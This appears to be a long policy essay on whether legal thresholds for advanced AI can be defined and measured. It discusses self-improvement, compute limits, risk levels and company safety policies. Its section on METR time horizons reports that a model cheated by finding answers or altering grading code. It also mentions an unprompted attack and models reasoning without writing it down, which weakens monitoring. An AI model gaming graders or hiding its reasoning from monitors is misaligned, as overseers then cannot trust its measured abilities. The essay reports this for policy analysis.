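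The sceptics are probably right that nothing mysterious happens inside the model. But a jump produced by all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because the consequences could also arrive quite suddenly. If a power station has 20 defences, a hacker who gets through 19 does no damage to the turbines, but one who gets through all 20 may black out a city. An all-or-nothing score describes that danger better than partial credit does. Partial credit is more useful as a warning, because a regulator who saw reliability at each step rise from 80% to 90% could work out the chance of getting through all 20 defences at 95%.

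### What the broad trends show

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, is the best public measure of whether overall AI capability has jumped. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, finds that the best score has risen nearly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Several models that people greeted as historic came out in that time, and none broke the trend.

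Epoch AI also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Confirming this change took a good deal of later data. An average over many tests can also hide a jump in one ability, and a one-point gain on the index may not always represent the same improvement in capability.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in May 2026 that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own had improved faster than its earlier trends suggested. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack.

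The first completed attack alone is weak evidence of a sudden step. Under the formula above, a model 90% reliable at each step would finish all 32 steps about 3% of the time, and one 95% reliable would finish about 19% of the time. The institute's finding about trends is stronger evidence, because it compares the results with what evaluators expected from earlier progress. But a trend based on a few years of fast-changing models can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a new training method that suits the task.

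The steady index and the surge in hacking are compatible, because developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as whether a hacking attempt got into a system. A law that relied on one index of general capability could therefore miss a dangerous advance in a single field.

### Why AI research might be different

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest for adoption inside AI companies. A company can use its own model to build the next one without first finding customers or retraining an industry.

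On 28 September 2026, leading researchers set out the possibility that automating AI R&D could trigger an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, says that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research. Because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Those systems would help to build better ones, and years of progress might take months or less. The researchers think the preliminary evidence suggests that this could happen despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

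They do not claim that it will. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, adds that they list hardware limits among the things that could slow or prevent the process. People who work on this disagree even about the starting point. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the experts discussed whether AI in research was leading to full automation or was simply the latest useful software tool.

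History gives sceptics of a threshold event some support. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds that societies eventually absorbed writing, printing, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet into new institutions. This is a reasonable basis for expecting institutions to adapt again. But none of these earlier technologies could design a better version of itself, so they are a poor guide to the most important question here, which is whether AI that can do so would advance in a sudden step.

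It is also not always clear what the break would be. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that top AI developers believed their technology had reached the "singularity", which it described as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research without people. If any feedback counts, the event has already happened, and a law using that definition would have taken effect long ago.

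### What companies have reported

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its own models lead. According to GovAI, the models completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

The increase might be another example of the arithmetic above, even though it looks like a break. If each research task had 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 79.5% to 93.5% would increase the share of tasks completed from 1% to 26%. Real research is more varied, and some of the increase may have come from staff learning to delegate more.

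A better test is whether research has become faster, and the evidence for that is less dramatic. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, though METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Progress can speed up by much less than the share of automated work suggests, because the remaining work may be harder and experiments still need computers. If AI did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast.

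OpenAI's figures also show a rapid change in how its researchers work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably spend this much because the agents help, but the spending doesn't measure how much they help or establish whether better agents would make the next model arrive sooner.

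METR looked for a more direct answer in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, by METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. METR let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend, enough for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. The models made only small contributions.

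That result supports *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is fruit on the low branches, but its early speed is a poor guide to how it will do at the top of the tree. NanoGPT was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements. Frontier models have since improved, so the test is worth running again.

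### How strong the feedback would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judge the strength of the self-improvement loop by whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating research would not be enough to guarantee it, because progress could still slow down if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

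Their condition multiplies three links in the loop:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power a given level of capability requires. The first term measures how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this term at about 1. They estimate the third term at 6.5, using the Epoch index to measure capability. The condition therefore holds when the middle term exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

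They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold.

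On this evidence, AI research was not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also think that a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure below 9% per point. But 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have added much more than the first ones. If productivity had risen by half over the first 12 points and then reached four times its original level over the last 4, each of those last points would have added about 28%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon, but they call the calculation very rough and have almost no direct evidence for the middle term.

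Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving the first process further barely helps. The authors expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will probably help with some parts of research much more than others.

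An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and making its own training cheaper, without improving nearly as much at running a hospital. That would partly vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor, since the wider economy might change slowly. It would be less reassuring for security, because hacking uses skills similar to those that would improve fastest.

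In its note on the paper, METR considers several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. It finds none of them overwhelming and concludes that nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Whether the break would happen at a level of capability

There could be a real break without a capability threshold that marks it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats improvements in AI somewhat as epidemiologists treat infections. If each improvement leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation, the gains grow, and if it leads to less than one, they fade. He calculates this number as

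*R* = *χa*/*σ*

where *a* is how much better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives review and testing to reach the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The break comes when *R* rises above 1.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a law. Suppose a company's model gives *a* = 1.2 and *σ* = 0.8, but only half the gain survives because staff take a long time to check the model's work. Then *R* is 0.75, and improvements fade. If the company reorganises its checking so that 80% of the gain survives, *R* rises to 1.2 and improvements no longer fade. A capability test would give the same result before and after the reorganisation, because the model is the same.

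Several companies could also reach the threshold together when none had reached it alone. For example, if there are two competitors, each improvement at one might lead to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same company and, through published research and shared tools, 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain growth by itself, but together they could, because each improvement would lead to 1.1 more across the two. A regulator that examined each company separately would find both below the threshold.

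Burtsev's model is theoretical, and nobody has measured these quantities at a real company, but it weakens the usual argument for a capability threshold. A fixed level might still be a useful warning, as long as nobody mistakes it for the point where the danger begins.

The time each development cycle takes also limits how sudden a break could be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the cycle time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Burtsev finds a similar limit: if *R* were 1.5 and research were otherwise very fast, an early gain would double about every ten months with a six-month development cycle, and about every three and a half months with a two-month cycle. This gives some support to Amodei's waiting period, which would set a minimum cycle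 length. But growth can be too fast for a legislature to keep up with even if it doesn't approach infinity.

### What would show that a break had happened

A very capable new model or a year of unusually fast progress would not be enough to show that AI progress has become a self-sustaining loop. Companies have been roughly doubling or tripling both their chips and their researchers every year, so progress could accelerate without much help from AI. Burtsev adds that a loop that has just become self-sustaining may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

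Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI has left the pattern of earlier technologies. Two bear directly on this question. The first is whether simple trends stop predicting performance across many fields at once, which the Epoch index has not yet shown. The second is whether AI materially improves its own training without human oversight. This test could give a false alarm, since AI might run its own training and still improve slowly. The other three are whether AI outgrows its need for scarce chips and data, whether harm grows faster than oversight, and whether schools, courts and labour markets become overwhelmed within months. The last two would be convincing, but they would be met too late for a law meant to prevent the harm.

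The clearest evidence would come from successive generations of models at one company. If each generation arrived faster than the last while the company's staff, chips and spending on data stayed about the same, AI would be the most likely cause. A temporary burst of progress would become a less plausible explanation if this continued for three or four generations. Improvement on tasks that are hard to check, such as choosing which research questions to pursue, would suggest that the acceleration was broad. There are early signs of such improvement. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

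A company is unlikely to hold its chips and staff constant for an experiment, but it could run a smaller one. It could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and leave the others with the previous model for two months. Evaluators could compare how much each group improved a training method. If the new model scored one point higher on the Epoch index and its users were 15% more productive, the result would be at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. The company would have to repeat the trial with each new model, because a single result could easily be luck.

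Regulators do not yet have the figures needed to tell whether AI self-improvement will come. In their September paper, Hinton, Bengio and others ask companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning of self-improvement, although they doubt it will come. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on one of the figures needed, what companies spend on running AI for their own research.

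## Whether a threshold can be written down in advance

Legislators who want a trigger have to choose an indicator before anyone knows whether self-improvement will take off. The five main kinds are the computing power used to train a model, a written description of what a model can do, an estimate of the risk it poses, the speed of AI research, and AI's effect on the economy. A good indicator would track the danger closely, leave time to respond, be hard to game and stay valid as AI methods change, but none of the five meets all four criteria.

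| | Does it track the danger? | Does it leave lead time? | Can developers game it? | Does it stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Poorly, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability | Yes, a developer knows the size of a run before it starts | Fairly easily, by stopping just short of the line | No, better methods need less compute for the same ability |
| **Described capability** | Fairly well, though harm also depends on attackers and defences | Some, if the description covers an early stage of the ability | Yes, by testing weakly or reading vague words narrowly | Mostly, though the tests go out of date |
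| **Level of risk** | Best in principle, because it concerns the harm itself | Yes, if the estimate comes before training or release | Yes, by choosing favourable assumptions | Yes, but experts must keep redoing the estimate |
| **Speed of AI research** | Well for runaway self-improvement, poorly for weapons and hacking | Little, unless expected speed counts too | Yes, because the company holds the data | Mostly, if the measure of progress holds up |
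| **Economic effect** | Poorly, because an attacker does not need wide adoption | Almost none | Not easily, because governments collect the figures | Yes |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden used in his 2023 order on AI.

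Drafters like compute because developers can estimate it before training begins. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and few companies can afford such runs, so a compute threshold spares small firms. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends using it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

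A fixed limit on compute also weakens as training methods improve, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research too. If efficiency triples every year, roughly the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/3ᵗ operations in *t* years, a 27-fold drop after three years. The table shows how the requirement falls for a capability that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in 2026.

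| Year | Operations needed | Above California's line? | Above the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2029 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

Developers keep using more computing power to train models, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The largest models were already trained with about 100 times the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can burden developers of ordinary models while missing dangerous models that were trained efficiently. It also doesn't count the computing a model does while it answers, which is how chain-of-thought reasoning adds capability.

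These faults are tolerable in the two laws, where the developer of a wrongly classified model has to do some testing and paperwork. Mistakes would be far more serious under a law that halted development at 10²⁶ operations, and each year that law would fail to cover more of the models that worried its drafters.

### Levels of risk

Other dangerous industries often regulate risk directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues suggest that governments and AI companies set similar limits, which they call risk thresholds, and use them in three steps:

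1. They decide how likely a given harm may be, such as a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage.
2. Experts build a risk model, which traces the ways a capability could lead to that harm.
3. They work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and use it to help set a capability threshold.

A risk threshold, which sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm, would make a government say how much danger it accepts. It would also expose inconsistencies, such as a hacking threshold that tolerated far more expected harm than a biological one. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm would be too high.

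Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes a biological attack succeed, and experts think the model adds 1 in 100,000 to each attempting group's chance of success. If two groups try each year, the added risk is about 1 in 50,000, well within the limit. If 20 groups try, it is about 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. The model is the same in both cases, and its developer probably has no idea how many groups there are.

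Aviation regulators can check their risk estimates against a long record of flights, but AI has few comparable incidents. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

Choosing the limit would be hard too. Among the industries and countries reviewed, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

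A threshold based on the danger a model adds also needs a baseline. If a company may count its rivals' models as part of the existing danger, it can say that its own adds almost nothing, and every rival can say the same. A statute could avoid this by tying the baseline to a fixed year, as some companies' capability thresholds already do. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools, and one of Anthropic's weapons thresholds uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

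### The speed of research and economic effects

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets an unusually detailed threshold for research speed. A developer meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

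Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor. In the policy's example, bigger training runs and better algorithms together make training effectively nine times larger in a normal year. At double the rate, a year's progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times larger.

The result also depends on the baseline. In 2025 Anthropic used the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. The new version of its policy requires double the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This is a better test of whether AI is the cause, because progress can speed up for other reasons. But the Epoch index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a new baseline could nearly double the required speed even if the multiplier stayed the same.

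A threshold like this is appropriate if the fear is runaway self-improvement, and it does not depend on any particular training method. It would not cover a model that helped terrorists without speeding up research. Applying it also requires information that companies want to keep secret. Anthropic let METR study its internal data but redacted much of the resulting report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drove the speed-up could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

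Few people have proposed economic thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a public consultation in which five of the 45 participants suggested them, referring to the value that AI adds by automating research and development. A threshold for the whole economy, such as a jump in productivity, would be crossed too late to prevent an attack, but it might suit slower harms. American law already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes a set rate, and a legislature could do something similar for jobs lost to AI.

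### What the experts agreed on

The consultation accompanied a survey of experts in autumn 2024. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited were from a network of policy experts convened by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest were AI researchers. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

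| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
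| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents disagreed most about whether to use compute at all, and second most about whether capability thresholds should help decide when to pause development. Private-sector respondents were the main outliers on compute. They slightly opposed using it to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79).

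The surveyed experts were more supportive of pausing at a "red line", which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They gave the use of red lines to decide on a pause an average rating of 0.93. They were therefore fairly open to a threshold event, though agreeing on the wording of a red line is harder than approving of one in general.

The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants volunteered doubts. Schuett and colleagues took "future-proof" to mean that a threshold should be updated frequently, not that its wording should last. The experts therefore wanted thresholds that outsiders can check and that change often. Both aims are reasonable, but every change gives outsiders a new threshold to learn and developers a new one to plan around.

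### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it has had the longest to learn how written thresholds work in practice. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic described the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

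Anthropic abandoned this structure in February 2026, when it announced that capability levels set in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

In biology, for example, Claude had become good enough to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

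Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 even though it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. That part of the policy worked, and the company thinks the requirement led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. That did not work, and Anthropic found it hard to make the case to others while it was unsure itself.

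Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change: the US government had shown little interest in AI safety, and no company could implement some of the safeguards for the later levels alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, has described a security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for those levels, but it said this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

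Anthropic's new policy still has capability thresholds, but it no longer attaches a fixed set of safeguards to each. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic now promises to delay development for this purpose only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

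The biological evidence seems ambiguous, and a regulator with the same test results would also have struggled to tell whether the threshold had been reached. But Anthropic also had an incentive to find the threshold ambiguous, because the rewrite released it from an expensive promise. That incentive probably explains some of the rewrite.

The threshold for research speed was tested in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The threshold was a doubling, in the middle of that range, so even an outside team with unusual access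 could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which says the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold.

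Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations gives the threshold some lead time, which a measure of past speed alone would lack, but it also meant that the crossing depended on a company's forecast about models that did not exist yet. A law could use the same wording, but a developer that wanted to avoid the consequences would forecast slower progress.

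### How OpenAI applied its hacking thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. A model is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

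- With suitable tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI applied both levels within about seven months. In February 2026 it treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classed Astra as Critical.

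The written definitions concern what a model can do. The February and August decisions had a weaker basis: OpenAI could not show that the model was below the threshold. This may well have been the right way to decide, but it is a different test from the written one. It can be impossible to show that a model is below the threshold because the model is dangerous, or because the evaluators have run out of hard enough tests.

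Even with good evidence, evaluators could disagree about what the words mean. If a model found serious flaws in 12 hospital and banking systems, one evaluator might call that "many" and another might want to see flaws in power stations and military networks too. The unprompted attack on Hugging Face raises similar doubts about the second condition, because the framework does not specify how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened", or how original a strategy must be to count as new.

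To know what changed between August and September, an outsider would need to see the test results compared with each phrase of the definition. Astra might have done better in later tests, or OpenAI might have started to interpret the definition more strictly. The difference matters because reaching Critical halts development, as does reaching OpenAI's upper threshold for automated research. A company can work with a loose definition that has strict consequences because it interprets its own wording, but a developer in court would contest every word.

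### Whether a vague threshold can still work

Supporters of thresholds reasonably reply that an imprecise threshold can still be useful if a model is treated as having crossed it whenever there is doubt. Anthropic did this for biological capabilities and OpenAI did it for hacking, and both put safeguards in place without first establishing what their models could do. A statute could do the same by requiring developers to prove that their models fall below the threshold.

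The probability needed to justify a response depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a miss. If a miss would be nine times as harmful, officials should act when the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is above 10%, so a model that evaluators put at 30% should get the safeguards. If the response were so disruptive that a false alarm would do as much harm as a miss, officials should act only above 50%. The same 30% estimate can therefore justify better security but not a halt across the industry. Supporters of a ban think a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, so they would act on a much smaller chance, but then the wording of the threshold would hardly matter.

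If a model counts as over the threshold whenever its developer cannot rule the capability out, the threshold partly measures the limits of the available tests. Once models pass every quick test, developers cannot show that these or later models fall below the threshold, so all of them count as over it. That could happen years before the danger arrives or only shortly before. Developers would have a commercial reason to invent harder tests, but they would also be tempted to invent tests that readily clear models, so a law would have to prevent them from choosing the tests.

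A national law would reduce Anthropic's difficulty in persuading others, because a rival would have to obey it whether or not the evidence convinced it. The difficulty would return under a treaty, where a government that doubted the evidence could refuse to act.

Statutes often use vague words. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, though nobody has written down in advance what that requires on every road. Since 1974, British safety law has relied on the idea that risks should be as low as "reasonably practicable". Koessler and colleagues explain that this usually means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find the standard vague and think it discourages innovation, but it has spread to nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight.

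British nuclear regulation combines numerical limits with a standard of reasonableness. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must do what is reasonable. An AI law could similarly exempt small models, require development to stop if a model has any of a few plainly described abilities, and impose a duty of reasonable safety on developers of everything in between.

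The comparison is weaker for the threshold that stops development. "Reasonable care" has a fairly clear meaning because courts have applied it to a vast number of accidents. A court asked whether a model could disempower humanity would have no earlier cases to consult, and if supporters of a ban are right, waiting for a bad case to learn from would be too dangerous. Standards are also better suited to judging conduct afterwards than to fixing the day on which a power begins, so they fit a developer's duty to be careful much better than a threshold event.

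Legislators can also let someone else revise the threshold, as Amodei and the sponsors of the American ban bill propose. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute figure without a new Act. Some power like this seems unavoidable, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, faster than any legislature could work.

An agency that can update a threshold can also weaken it, and changing the baseline can do that without attracting much notice. One safeguard would be to let the agency tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after publishing its reasons and showing which existing models would no longer be covered. The experts in the 2024 survey would probably want more than an agency, since they preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08) to governments acting alone.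 But a panel that large might struggle to revise thresholds as quickly as AI is changing.

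## Whether crossing a threshold can be measured

Applying a legal threshold requires measuring an AI system and comparing the result with the cut-off. Suppose a law takes effect when a system reaches a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, meaning it has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled human 24 hours. METR has published time horizons for leading models since March 2025, and they are probably the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR's 2026 results for two models do not settle whether either had reached 24 hours, even though that cut-off sounds precise enough for a court.

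OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the answers or altering the grading code. METR's result was 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave 71 hours, which is roughly what one would expect if METR left them out.

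For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a statistical interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

| Model | What the law might use | Reading | Has the model reached 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The middle figure | 71 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |
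| Claude Mythos Preview | Bottom of the interval | 8.5 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Main estimate | At least 16 hours | Not on this evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Top of the interval | 55 hours | Yes |

No scoring rule for cheating is obviously right. If a model reads the answers, its result doesn't show whether it could have done the task without them. Counting cheating as failure also creates a bad incentive. A model that cheated on every task would have a measured horizon near zero, so a developer could stay under the threshold with a less honest model.

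### How METR derives a time horizon

The 24 hours refer to the time a person would need. The model itself may take much less. METR's calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, according to a review of its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as 4 hours long.
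2. A model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores its answers.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve amounts to a simple rule about odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (*H*/*t*)ᵇ

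Here *H* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is 24 hours and *b* is 1, the odds of success on a 6-hour task are 4 to 1, so the model succeeds 80% of the time. On a 96-hour task it succeeds 20% of the time.

Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The rate a law should use depends on the harm. A hacker who can retry without getting caught does well with a 50% success rate, because five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. A company that handed its research over to AI would need far more reliability. A law aimed at automated research should therefore probably use the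 80% horizon, and one aimed at hacking might reasonably use 50% or less.

The human times are also a weak point. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. The original study also counted an attempt as failed if the person gave up or ran out of time after eight hours. Leaving out those attempts may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

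### Why the tasks run out

METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails some tasks and completes others, but strong models complete nearly all of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of the test, used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the other 26.

The lack of hard tasks makes the estimates very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that such measurements are "extremely noisy".

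The test needs longer tasks as models improve, but adding them changes the measure. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. If a statute referred to METR's time horizon without fixing the list of tasks, routine maintenance of the test could move a model across the legal threshold in either direction. Fixing the list would prevent this, but models would soon complete every task on it.

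A legislature can't safely estimate its lead time from the trend in AI time horizons either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, whereas difficulty rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast based on the years when models were progressing from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks could predict that they will reach a 24-hour time horizon earlier than they actually do.

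Other tests have also become too easy to give precise measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a set of tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters for oversight because people cannot monitor reasoning that a model never writes down. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. The same project's median prediction, based on earlier data, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

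### What METR found in November

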